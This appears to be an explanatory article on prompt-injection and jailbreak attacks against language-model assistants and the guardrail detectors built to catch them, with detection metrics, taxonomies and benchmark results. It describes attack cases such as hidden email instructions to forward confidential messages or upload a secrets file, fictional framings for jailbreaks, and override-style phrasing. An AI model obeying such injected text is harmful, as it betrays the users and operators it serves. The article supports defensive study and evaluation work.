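# From LLM Security Research to Guardrail Tools: Prompt-Injection and Jailbreak Filters and the Tests Behind Them

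## Prompt injection, jailbreaks and guardrails

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. An untrusted person writes text that makes the model follow their instructions. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make a model produce something that its developer has trained or instructed it to refuse. Companies that deploy language models defend against both with guardrails, which are checks outside the model that inspect, block or change its inputs, outputs or actions. Many guardrails contain a detector, which classifies text as an attack or benign. Most detectors grew out of published security research, which supplied the names of the attacks, the examples used to train the detectors and the tests their makers use to compare them. It is less clear whether good scores on those tests indicate how well a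 detector will work against a live attacker.

### Why a model can take data for instructions

A language model reads text as a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). For each request, a company's email assistant might assemble a prompt from the company's standing instructions, the user's question and the text of the relevant emails, which the model then continues. Developers mark these parts, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a scheme in which tags divide the sequence into ranked roles such as system, user and tool. System instructions outrank the user's, and the model should treat text from a tool (a web page, a file, an email) as information, not as instructions.

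However, the tags are just more tokens in the sequence, and nothing outside the model enforces the ranking. To test how much the tags affect the model, Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a small classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Since only the tags differed, the classifier could learn nothing else. They then ran it on a conversation in which they had labelled everything as user text, including passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning. The classifier still gave those passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning. That figure comes from one short conversation about gardening in one model, but the pattern held in other models. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a language model that calls tools to carry out a task) leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the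 measured confusion between roles was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

Security engineers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a fragment of database code into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries solve that problem by sending the command and the values separately, so the database can never interpret a value as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is misleading because a language model has no such division to enforce and only ever predicts the next token. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. His wording is perhaps a little strong, given that the classifier of Ye and colleagues could read the tags from the model's activations. The activations therefore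 contain a signal that separates instructions from data, but there is no guarantee that the model's output will follow it.

### Who attacks whom

The email assistant has at least three kinds of attacker to worry about.

In a direct injection, the user attacks the company that runs the assistant by typing text meant to override the company's instructions. The user may want to read those instructions or get unrelated work done at the company's expense.

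In an indirect injection, the user is the victim. For example, an attacker sends the user an email with text telling the user's AI assistant to forward confidential messages to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads that email along with the rest. If the model treats the text as an instruction, it forwards the messages, and the user may never see the text that caused it.

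In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the model's own restrictions. This doesn't require a third party or instructions from a company. For example, a user who wants a convincing scam letter, which the developer trained the model to refuse to write, might ask for it as part of a fictional scene in the hope that the model won't refuse. The people at risk are those who receive the letter.

The software developer Simon Willison, who popularised the term "prompt injection", counts an attack as prompt injection only if an application has combined trusted and untrusted text in one prompt, according to definitions reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using the term when they meant jailbreaking. Usage still varies, and in 2025 the security vendor Pillar Security pointed out that two standard catalogues of threats,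 the OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, both file jailbreaking under prompt injection. This grouping has some logic, since both attacks work through crafted input and a single text can do both. But a filter trained to spot fictional framings in user requests may fail to detect an instruction hidden in an invoice.

### The first demonstrations

Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022 under the name "command injection". It became widely known that September, when Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter using GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. He asked it to translate a text that contained a contrary instruction, and GPT-3 followed that instruction instead. It did so again after he added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed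 the current name the day after Goodside's posts. He observed that developers were building products on GPT-3 by joining strings of text, the same habit that had made SQL injection possible, and he wished for an interface that took instructions and data separately. A reader replied that one OpenAI model already had such an interface and was still vulnerable. Within days, Twitter users were making a recruitment startup's bot disclose its instructions and post a threat against the US president.

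In November, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) measured how often short handwritten attacks worked against 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page. It studied goal hijacking, where the attacker makes the model print a chosen phrase, and prompt leaking, where the attacker extracts the application's instructions. The best settings succeeded 58.6% of the time for hijacking and 23.6% for leaking. Success depended heavily on wording, and another phrasing of the leaking attack worked only 2.9% of the time. It also depended on the model, with hijacking rates ranging from 13.8% on the weakest version of GPT-3 to 58.6% on the newest version tested. Plausibly, models that are better at following instructions are also more likely to follow an attacker's.

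The work described so far assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption in *Not what you've signed up for*, which introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". Microsoft had just added a chatbot to Bing that could read the web page open in the user's browser, and Greshake and colleagues found that instructions hidden from the user on that page could steer the chatbot. They also described injections delivered by email, including one that could spread as a worm if an assistant both read and sent mail. They noted that some systems had no input filter for retrieved content.

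According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works at Pillar Security, told that year's conference that prompt injection remains unsolved at the architectural level. Fogel also said that a successful injection once produced a bad answer but can now set off a chain of actions.

### Where a guardrail can sit

A guardrail can check the user's input, the output a tool returns to the model, or the model's own output. Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, supports all three, with separate checks for each tool call the agent proposes and for the final answer to the user. The checks on tool calls and tool outputs are still in preview, according to Microsoft's current documentation.

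The effect of blocking depends on where the detector runs. When it blocks a user's input, the request never reaches the model and the user gets a refusal. If the detector was wrong, the user can at least see the mistake and rephrase or complain.

A guardrail that blocks at the tool output withholds a document from the agent. The email assistant would then produce a summary with one message missing, and if that message was harmless, the user may never learn that it was left out. This is a reason to use a milder response than blocking. Anthropic describes such a design for auto mode, a setting in which its Claude agent runs most actions without asking for approval. A detector scans files, web pages and other tool outputs before they enter the agent's context. When a text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the detector lets it through but adds a warning to treat it as suspect and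 keep to what the user asked for.

A guardrail at the output or action stage works after the model has read the attack and perhaps accepted it. It stops the consequence, so the confidential messages are not forwarded. Auto mode also has a check here, a second classifier that judges each action before it executes. Because a proposed action is a discrete event, a guardrail can also hand it to a person. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the documentation for an agent programming toolkit, describes checks that can allow, block, redact or retry, and that can also wait for human approval of tool calls.

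A check in one place doesn't protect the others. An input filter that scans the user's request for an email summary will miss an attack in the email itself. Developers can also create this gap by accident when they configure guardrails. In Foundry, an agent's guardrail completely replaces the guardrail on the underlying model. If the developer leaves the tool-response check out of the agent's guardrail, no check scans what the tools return, however strict the model's own guardrail is.

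### Thresholds, hits and false alarms

A detector usually returns a score, and whoever deploys it picks the threshold above which it flags the text. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign texts it flags. The counts below come from an invented test of 200 attacks and 1,000 benign emails.

| Threshold | Attacks flagged (of 200) | Benign emails flagged (of 1,000) | TPR | FPR |
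|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 180 | 50 | 90% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 140 | 10 | 70% | 1% |

Both rows show the same detector at different thresholds. Raising the threshold cuts the false alarms from 50 to 10 but lets 40 more attacks through, so a TPR means little without its FPR. Researchers therefore often report the TPR at a fixed FPR, commonly 1%, at which this detector's TPR is 70%. The usefulness of an alarm also depends heavily on how common attacks are, which doesn't affect either rate.

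The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Perez and Ribeiro's 58.6% figure is an ASR measured without a detector.

### Why a missed attack is not yet a successful one

A detector that catches 70% of attacks (a TPR of 70%) can leave an ASR below 30%, because an injection that gets past the detector succeeds only if the model follows it and the agent is able to carry it out.

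Ye and colleagues gave an agent access to a command line and a local file of secrets, and asked it to summarise a web page. The page hid a standard injection, a fake user command to upload the file to an outside server. They ran 100 attacks and counted a success only when the agent uploaded the file. They describe no detector in this set-up, so the true positive rate (TPR) was in effect zero. Even so, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 0 and 2% for every model except OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, for which it was 26%.

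If a guardrail blocks everything it flags, the relation is

ASR = (1 − TPR) × q,

where q is the share of the missed attacks that go on to succeed. Take the detector from the table at the stricter threshold, which misses 60 attacks out of 200. In front of a model that falls for 2% of what reaches it, about one attack succeeds, an ASR of 0.6%. With q at 26% it is about 16 attacks, or 7.8%. And a detector with a TPR of 90% in front of a model that obeys everything leaves an ASR of 10%, five times worse than a model with a q of 2% and no detector whatever.

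The formula is accurate only if q, measured on attacks in general, also holds for the attacks that a particular detector misses. Those attacks may be unusual. An oddly worded injection could evade the detector but also fail to influence the model, making the true ASR lower than the formula predicts. The detector could also miss the texts that read most like an ordinary user's request, which the model is most likely to obey, making the true ASR higher. An attacker who revises the text after each failure changes both the detector's miss rate and q. The formula also fails for a guardrail that only warns, because an attack can still succeed after the detector has caught it. Measuring a system's ASR therefore requires testing attacks on the whole system.

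### From attack paper to product

Most guardrail tools grow out of research in a similar way. A paper demonstrates and names an attack. Its examples, or the code that generates them, go into a data set along with benign texts. For example, Perez and Ribeiro released a framework that composes attack prompts from interchangeable parts, and Greshake and colleagues published their demonstrations and all their attack prompts. A developer trains a detector on this kind of data and reports its score on a public benchmark. A company then builds the detector into a product or trains a similar one.

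Guardrail tools often keep the names that researchers gave to attacks. *AprielGuard* (2025), the paper on a guardrail model, includes "goal hijacking" and "prompt leakage" in its table of attack techniques, three years after Perez and Ribeiro measured both on GPT-3. Microsoft's Foundry lists "user prompt attacks" and "indirect attacks" as separate risks, roughly the distinction that Greshake and colleagues drew in 2023. Some sellers are less specific. Pillar Security found some promising "prompt injection protection" on their product pages without saying whether that covers jailbreaks, direct injection or indirect injection. David C advises buyers to beware of anyone who claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to look for suppliers who understand how their product reduces the risk.

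## How attack taxonomies become labels for a filter

Before training a detector, developers have to decide what it should output, and they usually start from a taxonomy, a scheme that sorts attacks into named categories. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) collected 44 taxonomies, standards and label schemes for prompt injection and jailbreaks, with 1,488 categories in total. Of these, 779 at least partly describe how an attacker builds the text, while the other 709 describe something else, such as how the text reaches the model or what the attacker wants. The same attack can fit many of these schemes, but a filter can only use categories that it can assign before the model acts on the text.

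### What the taxonomies sort by

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, sorted jailbreaks by two proposed reasons why a model's safety training fails to stop them. The first, competing objectives, is a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. For example, an attacker might dictate the style of the answer so that a refusal no longer fits. The second, mismatched generalisation, arises because a model learns to read many more kinds of text in pretraining, its first and broadest stage of training, than its safety training covers. A request in an unusual encoding may get an answer because nobody trained the model to refuse requests in that form.

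Wei and colleagues checked the first idea by changing details of their attacks. When they inverted one attack's style rules to invite an apology instead of forbidding it, the attack failed on every prompt in the set. Attacks built on the two principles succeeded on over 96% of the harmful prompts they tried against the leading models of early 2023. The principles are useful for constructing attacks but make awkward labels, because whether they apply to a text depends on the model. An encoding exploits mismatched generalisation only in a model that can read it and hasn't learned to refuse requests written in it, so further safety training could make the label wrong even if the text stays the same. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two reasons as a prominent hypothesis, and tried to refine them by examining which language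 domains a model's training had covered.

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) sorts attacks into 29 techniques, drawn from earlier lists and from tricks people used in a public competition. The researchers first had to standardize the terms, because earlier papers had used different names for similar tricks and very similar names for different ones. Many of the techniques contain others. For example, a "context ignoring attack" combines a simple instruction with a second one to disregard the rest of the prompt, which also makes it a "compound instruction attack". Almost all the injections in the competition data were compound, so that label does little to distinguish them from each other.

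Greshake and colleagues, who introduced indirect injection, sorted attacks by how the text reaches the model and what harm it threatens. An injection that arrives by email and spreads as a worm is classified by both, whatever its wording. BIPIA, a benchmark of injections hidden in emails, tables and code, sorts by the attacker's goal. As Liu (2026) explains in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, a task-irrelevant injection makes the model do an unrelated task, while a task-relevant one changes how it answers the user's own request, for example by reversing the text. The remaining text attacks are "targeted", meaning they pursue a specific result for the attacker. Detectors that catch attacks with one of these goals often miss attacks with another.

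Security teams also work from three practitioner lists. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has put prompt injection first in every edition of its Top 10 for language-model applications since 2023. Damianakis and Psounis read its 2026 entry as dividing injections by delivery, propagation and encoding. MITRE ATLAS, run by a US research organisation, groups techniques by the tactics they serve and also records incidents, such as the theft of data through Slack's AI assistant. The 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2, from the US standards institute, classifies attacks by both the attacker's objective and the attacker's capabilities. The lists share little beyond the split between direct and indirect injection. Only ATLAS has a category for text that imitates the system's own formatting, such as a fake system message, so a team that took its labels from OWASP or NIST would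 have no label for it.

### From a category to an output

A category name alone is too vague to train a filter on. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes each step of turning a taxonomy into labels for a Meta model that checks users' prompts and models' responses for hazardous content.

Llama Guard defines six initial categories, each with a guideline on what counts as a violation: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Criminal planning covers crimes such as arson and theft, but only when no other category applies, so a text that encourages violence doesn't get two competing labels.

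Inan and colleagues then took the opening prompts from conversations that Anthropic had collected to study harmlessness, and had an internal Llama model write replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team, staff who attack its systems to test them, assigned every prompt and every reply a category and labelled it safe or unsafe. The 13,997 labelled prompt-reply pairs were spread very unevenly across the categories, with 3,915 prompts for criminal planning and 89 for suicide and self-harm. The team held back a quarter of the data for testing, so only about 22 prompts would have tested the self-harm category.

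Llama Guard is a language model that takes the written guidelines and the conversation as input. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the codes of any violated categories, and the probability of that first word serves as the detector's score. A developer with a different policy can put it in the prompt without retraining the model, along with two to four examples per category if necessary. This works only if the model applies the policy in the prompt instead of the categories it learned in training. To encourage this, Inan and colleagues removed all the violated categories from the guidelines in some training examples and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers.

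The instructions also specify whether to judge the user's message or the agent's. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger and the agent suggests stealing one from a zoo. The agent's answer counts as criminal planning even though the user's question is safe.

Llama Guard's categories are hazards, but a prompt injection need not contain anything hazardous. An email that tells an assistant to forward confidential messages fits none of its six categories well. Meta's Prompt Guard models, which are small text classifiers, label attacks instead. Prompt Guard 1 returned separate probabilities for injection and jailbreak. To score tool outputs, Liu used Meta's measure for indirect injection, which adds the two probabilities. Prompt Guard 2 has a single malicious label. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this label as covering any text that contains an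 intent to override system or user instructions, regardless of the type of attack.

With separate scores, a developer could act on the injection score for a document but ignore it for a user's message, where instructions are normal. The single label removes that option, but it means annotators don't have to separate two kinds of attack that can share the same words.

### One sentence with different labels

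Whether a text is an attack or benign can depend on things outside the text. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The table adds the case in which the user types the same sentence.

| Where the sentence appears | What the user wants | How the agent should treat it |
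|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | The report sent | As a command |
| In a document | A summary of the document | As content to report; obeying it would be a mistake |
| In a document | The document's instructions carried out | As a command |

The sentence in the second row is an attack if an outsider planted it to get hold of the report, but it could also be an ordinary line that the document's author wrote for a colleague. The agent shouldn't act on it in either case.

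A detector that receives nothing but the text can't tell these cases apart. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, define the usual arrangement: the detector takes a single string, keeps no memory of earlier requests and returns a binary decision. The same string therefore always gets the same answer. Suppose that a share p of the sentence's appearances are attacks. A detector that flags it is wrong in a share 1 − p of cases, and one that passes it is wrong in a share p. The lowest error rate any such detector can reach on that sentence is

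min(p, 1 − p).

If a given text is an attack in 30% of its appearances, a detector that sees only the text will be wrong about at least 30% of them, however much training data it has. Text-only detectors work as well as they do because attackers often write things that ordinary people don't.

Chang and colleagues propose nine properties for describing an injection, but an annotator can't label several of them from the injected text alone. The text usually shows whether an instruction is conditional. The annotator also needs to know what the user asked for to judge whether the instruction relates to the user's topic or would leave the user's task undone, and needs the system's policy to judge whether the source is trusted. An email asking for details of a share offering may be a legitimate request if it comes from a colleague and an attack if it comes from a stranger. The trust label can still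 mislead, because the attacker may be a colleague.

### Adding the task to the label

AlignSentinel, a detector from Jia and colleagues, compares each input with the higher-priority instruction that governs it. It checks a user's message against the system prompt and a tool output against the user's request. An input is "misaligned" if it contains an instruction that tries to override the intended task and "aligned" if its instruction is consistent with that task. A third class covers inputs with no relevant instruction. For example, a grammar tool that tells a writing assistant to simplify long sentences gives an aligned instruction, but a detector that treated every instruction in a tool output as an attack would flag it.

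The detector reads attention weights, numbers inside a language model that measure how much each token draws on each other token. For token i of the input and token j of the governing instruction, it collects the weights from every attention head in every layer into a vector z_ij. The simpler of its two versions averages these vectors,

z̄ = (1 / (|x| · |s|)) Σ_i Σ_j z_ij,

where |x| and |s| are the lengths of the input and the instruction in tokens. A small neural network then picks one of the three classes from z̄. The second version passes each vector through an encoder before averaging, which preserves more local detail. Both need a model whose attention weights the developer can read.

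To test it, Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o write a benchmark covering eight domains with ten agents each. They trained on eight agents per domain and tested on the other two. With each of three underlying models, the second version missed at most 3% of misaligned inputs and wrongly flagged at most 1% of aligned ones, averaged over the domains. On IHEval, a benchmark by other researchers, it missed 4% to 10% of the user prompts that conflicted with the system prompt and almost none of the conflicting tool outputs.

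These results are weaker evidence for the value of context than they first appear. Jia and colleagues also trained an ordinary text classifier on the same data and applied it to the tool outputs without the user's request. It missed at most 17% of misaligned tool outputs in any domain and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the others. It should have done much worse if the request decided the label. It probably did well because of how the examples are worded. In one, the user wants shoe coupons and the tool output proposes a resale scam, which looks suspicious whatever the user asked.

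The text classifier did much worse on direct injections, missing 72% in one domain and wrongly flagging 25% of benign inputs in another. Detecting these injections depends more on the governing instruction. In one example, the system prompt tells a coding assistant to avoid infinite loops and the user says they are acceptable. That contradicts the system prompt, but many companies would hesitate to call it an attack. Prompt Guard 2 missed at least 95% of the misaligned user prompts and at least 70% of the misaligned tool outputs, while wrongly flagging at most 1% of benign inputs. Jia and colleagues argue that existing detectors mistake aligned instructions for attacks, but Prompt Guard 2 rarely did. It probably missed so many attacks because its training examples contain explicit override language that many of the benchmark's examples lack.

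The third class also contributes less than the comparison with the task does. When Jia and colleagues trained AlignSentinel with only two classes, misaligned and everything else, its false-positive rate on tool outputs rose from at most 1% in each domain to at most 4%. The two-class version still did better than most of the alternatives.

They also tried an attack that searched for wording to lower the detector's confidence while still controlling the model. The detector missed 5% to 8% of these attacks, up from zero. Without any defence, the rewritten attacks succeeded against the model 17% to 20% of the time, down from 41% to 49%. The search ran for only 50 steps per attack, so an attacker who searched for longer might do better.

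A harder problem is that a malicious instruction can be aligned with the user's task. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, and a fraudster has sent one with the fraudster's own account number. The instruction to pay that account fits the task, so the agent would need to know whether the sender is really the supplier to catch it.

### Which labels people can agree on

Disagreement among annotators about labels limits the quality of a training set. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

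Attack techniques can be labelled quite consistently if the rules are strict. Damianakis and Psounis sort injections into six classes by how the attacker constructs the text, and give each class a test that an annotator can apply to the words alone. Further rules settle recurring hard cases. A claim of authority made in prose, for instance, counts as social engineering, while the same claim in a fake system tag counts as structural spoofing. They had a language model label 8,663 attacks and quote the words behind each label. Damianakis then labelled 300 of the attacks without seeing the model's labels. The two sets of labels matched with an F1 score of 0.97 for the classes and 0.92 for the 34 techniques within them (F1 penalises both extra and missing labels, and 1 is perfect). Damianakis helped write the rules, so other annotators might agree less with the model. In the HackAPrompt study,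 whose techniques overlap, GPT-4 agreed with the researchers' labels about 75% of the time.

But even a consistent technique label doesn't distinguish attacks from harmless text. Instruction manipulation, one of the six classes, includes plain commands. It covers 99% of the attacks from the public benchmarks and would also cover most ordinary user requests. Developers can use the scheme to check that a training set contains a good range of attacks, but they need other criteria to decide which texts are attacks.

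Categories based on the attacker's goal vary more. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) had six language models sort jailbreak prompts by type of attack. Their agreement was substantial for narrow categories such as keylogging and password cracking (kappa of at least 0.60) but lower for the broad category of malware (0.37). On prompts where two human annotators agreed, the models' majority vote matched them 71.1% of the time. The paper treats this as support for using the models in place of human experts, but a dataset with nearly three in ten labels wrong would be a poor basis for training a detector.

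Annotators agree most about the outcome of an attack. In *JailMeter* (2026), three annotators judged 100 pairs of malicious questions and model responses and reached a kappa of 0.86. In *INFUSE* (2026), annotators judged whether an injection had changed what an agent did or decided to do, and reached 0.851. Such labels work well for measuring attack success rates, but an input filter has to decide before they exist. Using them as training labels would also be a mistake, because a failed attack is still an attack. Damianakis and Psounis examined data from two injection competitions, in which only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their goal. The causes that Wei and colleagues proposed are even harder to use as labels, because establishing one requires running variations of the attack on a particular model.

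Labeling the route doesn't require an annotator, because an application already has data on whether a text came from its user or from a tool, and often on who sent it. A developer can pass that data to the detector along with the text if the detector has an input for it.

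## How text classifiers detect an injection

Most detectors are text classifiers built on small language models. The models need to be small because an application may run a detector on every message and tool output. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) timed four detectors at about 15 milliseconds per text, while GPT-4o took nearly eight seconds to make the same judgement.

### Patterns, similarity and perplexity

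Some filters don't need a trained classifier. The one that needs the least computation checks each text against a list of patterns for phrases common in known attacks, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. This takes microseconds, and anyone can see which phrase matched. But a list only covers wordings its author thought of, and an attacker can give the same order in other words or in another language. Broader patterns catch more of these but also flag more harmless text, such as a security newsletter that explains what prompt injection is.

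Vendors still use pattern matching alongside classifiers. StackOne, whose software scans the results of agents' tool calls, turns both on by default. Patronus Protect describes an engine that applies rules first, then small classifiers that take milliseconds, and runs full-size classifiers only on texts still in doubt.

A similarity filter compares each text with a library of known attacks. It converts every text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. If e(x) is the embedding of the incoming text and e(a_k) that of the k-th known attack, the score is the highest cosine similarity between them:

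sim(x) = max over k of e(x)·e(a_k) / (|e(x)| |e(a_k)|)

Such a filter can catch rewordings that a pattern list misses, and its operator can add a new attack to the library without retraining anything. But an attack unlike anything in the library gets through, and an article about attacks may score as high as a real attack. One hostile sentence in a long email may barely change the email's embedding.

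Perplexity filters measure how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1 … x_{i−1}) ),

where p is the probability the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. In 2023 Neel Jain and colleagues tested this defence against jailbreaks that a computer search had assembled token by token. Those strings looked like gibberish, so their perplexity was very high and the filter caught them easily. A handwritten injection, however, is ordinary prose with ordinary perplexity. Legitimate tool outputs full of serial numbers and fragments of code can look much stranger to the model, which makes perplexity a poor guide for an agent.

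### From a tool output to a decision

Suppose the email assistant's tool returns a thread of 2,000 tokens. The classifier first splits the text into tokens with its own tokeniser, which may differ from the protected model's.

Many classifiers can read only 512 tokens at a time, so developers have to decide how to handle longer inputs. The sample code in Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* cuts the text off at 512 tokens, and a developer who copied it would check only about a quarter of the thread. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* recommends splitting long inputs into segments and scanning them in parallel, which would mean four segments here.

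Sheltron, a detector released in 2026, reads text in windows of 1,024 tokens, each starting 768 tokens after the previous one. It would need three windows for the thread. Neighbouring windows share about 250 tokens, so any injection shorter than that appears whole in at least one window. Without the overlap, an injection on a boundary would be split in two, and each part may look harmless. StackOne's *The Leading Prompt Injection Defense* describes a classifier that scores every sentence separately. This shows which sentence caused an alarm, but the classifier can't use the surrounding sentences to interpret it.

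For each window, an encoder turns the tokens into vectors. The encoder is a neural network that interprets each token in the light of all the others in the window, including those that come later. The classifier then combines the vectors into a single vector h and computes a score from it:

z = w·h + b

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The logistic function in the second line turns z, which can be any number, into a score between 0 and 1. A z of 0 gives 0.5, and a z of 3 gives about 0.95. Some classifiers have two outputs, one for benign and one for attack, but the calculation is equivalent if z is the attack output minus the benign output.

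The score for the whole text is usually the highest score of any window, and the detector flags the text if that score reaches the threshold t:

S = max(s_1, …, s_m); flag if S ≥ t

If the four segments of the thread scored 0.02, 0.04, 0.91 and 0.03, S would be the maximum, 0.91, and the detector would flag the thread at a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9. The average would be 0.25, so the detector would miss the suspicious segment at either threshold. However, when the maximum is used, each extra segment gives a harmless text another chance to cause a false alarm.

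To calibrate its scores, Sheltron divides z by a constant called the temperature before applying the logistic function. The developers fit this constant on validation data, usually so that a score of 0.8 comes closer to meaning an 80% chance of an attack. Calibration doesn't change decisions at a threshold of 0.5, because s is above 0.5 whenever z is positive, whatever the temperature.

### What a classifier learns from labels

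Developers usually start with an encoder that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. They then fine-tune it on labelled examples, adjusting its weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For a text with label y (1 for an attack, 0 for a benign text) and score s, the loss is

L = −[ y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s) ],

averaged over the training set. An attack that scores 0.9 adds a loss of 0.11, and one that scores 0.1 adds 2.30, so training pushes hardest against confident mistakes.

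The training loss depends only on the classifier's scores and the labels. If the word "ignore" appears in many of the attacks and few of the benign texts, a classifier can reduce its loss by relying on that word, regardless of what the sentence means. It can also learn subtler patterns, such as that invoices rarely contain instructions addressed to an AI system. However, a classifier that sees only the text can't learn from training what the user wanted.

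The loss also doesn't directly constrain scores for kinds of text that are missing from the training set. Laiyer.ai warned in the model card (the documentation published with a model) for *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection*, an early detector, that the detector might not perform well on styles or topics it hadn't seen in training.

### Protect AI's detectors

The early detector *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection* dates from 2023 and is now in the catalogue of the security company Protect AI. It is a fine-tuned version of Microsoft's DeBERTa-v3 encoder with 184 million parameters. The data sets it is tagged with include attacks from the HackAPrompt competition and from Gandalf, a game in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. Most of the others are collections of ordinary prompts and instructions. People wrote the competition and game attacks to defeat a chatbot directly,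 so they are quite unlike an instruction hidden in an email.

Laiyer.ai reported an accuracy of 99.99% for this model. When Protect AI later tested it on 20,000 prompts from data sets not used in training, its accuracy fell to 94.8%. The second version, from 2024, scored 99.93% on its own evaluation set but 95.25% on those prompts.

Protect AI doesn't report a false-positive rate for the 20,000 prompts, but its other figures imply a rate of roughly 9%. The detector's precision of 91.59% (the share of flagged texts that were attacks) and recall of 99.74% (the same as the TPR) are consistent with the reported accuracy only if about half the prompts were attacks. An assistant that discarded flagged emails would lose about one in eleven harmless ones if its inbox resembled the test prompts.

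Protect AI says the second version handles only English, doesn't detect jailbreaks, and raises false alarms on system prompts. Outsiders know less about its training data. When a user asked about it (timesler, *Details of training dataset(s)*), a representative replied that the company balances transparency with confidentiality, and described the data as public sets plus custom injections based on research and user feedback.

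### Prompt Guard 1 and 2

Meta released its first Prompt Guard in 2024. According to Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the 86 million parameters in the name are only those in the main body of the network. Another 192 million store the embeddings of its vocabulary, which is large because the base model, mDeBERTa, is multilingual. Meta trained it on public collections of attacks and benign text, injections Meta generated itself, and attacks its testers had tried on earlier versions.

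The first version of Prompt Guard had a separate label for injections, and Meta's examples included a polite request to recommend one product over all others. Meta dropped the label in Prompt Guard 2, released in 2025, because it had found the label "too broad to be useful". The only malicious label left applies to explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, so a request in an invoice to pay a different account counts as benign if it makes no such attempt.

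Meta also changed the loss. It added a penalty based on energy, a quantity from research on recognising inputs unlike the training data. If z_0 and z_1 are the model's raw outputs for benign and malicious, the energy is

E = −log(e^(z_0) + e^(z_1)).

It becomes strongly negative when either output is large. With cross-entropy alone, the model can always reduce its loss on a benign training example by raising z_0 further. The penalty increases the loss when outputs on benign examples are large. Meta says this stops the model from overfitting to the benign texts in its training set. Otherwise, the model might mistake an unfamiliar benign text for an attack because it lacks the features the model learned to associate with those texts.

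The results below come from Meta's private jailbreak benchmark. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign text.

| Model | AUC, English | TPR at 1% FPR, English | Time for 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.998 | 97.5% | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% | 19.3 ms |

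The first version ranked attacks above benign texts 98.7% of the time but caught only 21.2% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. A few benign texts must have scored very high, which pushed the threshold above most of the attacks' scores. Meta attributes the improvement to the new loss, but it expanded the training data at the same time, so the benchmark can't show how much each change contributed.

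The 22M version is a smaller model for developers with limited computing power. Meta's developer page, *Prompt Guard*, suggests it for English-only applications. Its base model has no multilingual version, and the 22M version's AUC on other languages is 0.942, compared with 0.995 for the larger model.

### Trigger words and NotInject

Li and Liu call a detector over-defensive if it flags benign sentences because they contain words common in attacks. In one of their examples, a programmer asks whether to ignore a warning in some code. The second version of Protect AI's detector classified the question as an injection, and its attention weights were concentrated on the word "ignore".

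To measure the problem, Li and Liu built NotInject, a set of 339 benign texts full of such words. They began by counting words in a collection of attacks and a collection of benign prompts, then ranked the words in each from most to least frequent. For each word w they calculated

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w),

where R_b is its rank in the benign collection and R_m its rank among the attacks. A word ranked 3,000th in benign text and 50th in attacks would have a difference of 2,950, making it a strong candidate.

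GPT-4o-mini removed candidate trigger words that seemed irrelevant, and three people with security expertise rated the rest, leaving 113. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences around these words, 113 with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. The sentences cover everyday questions, technical queries, fiction and several languages. Li and Liu used the model again to check the sentences, then checked them by hand.

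They compared results on NotInject with those on ordinary benign prompts and on attacks from two other benchmarks. The table shows the share of texts flagged, calculated from their accuracy figures.

| Detector | Ordinary benign prompts flagged | NotInject flagged | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 73.2% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
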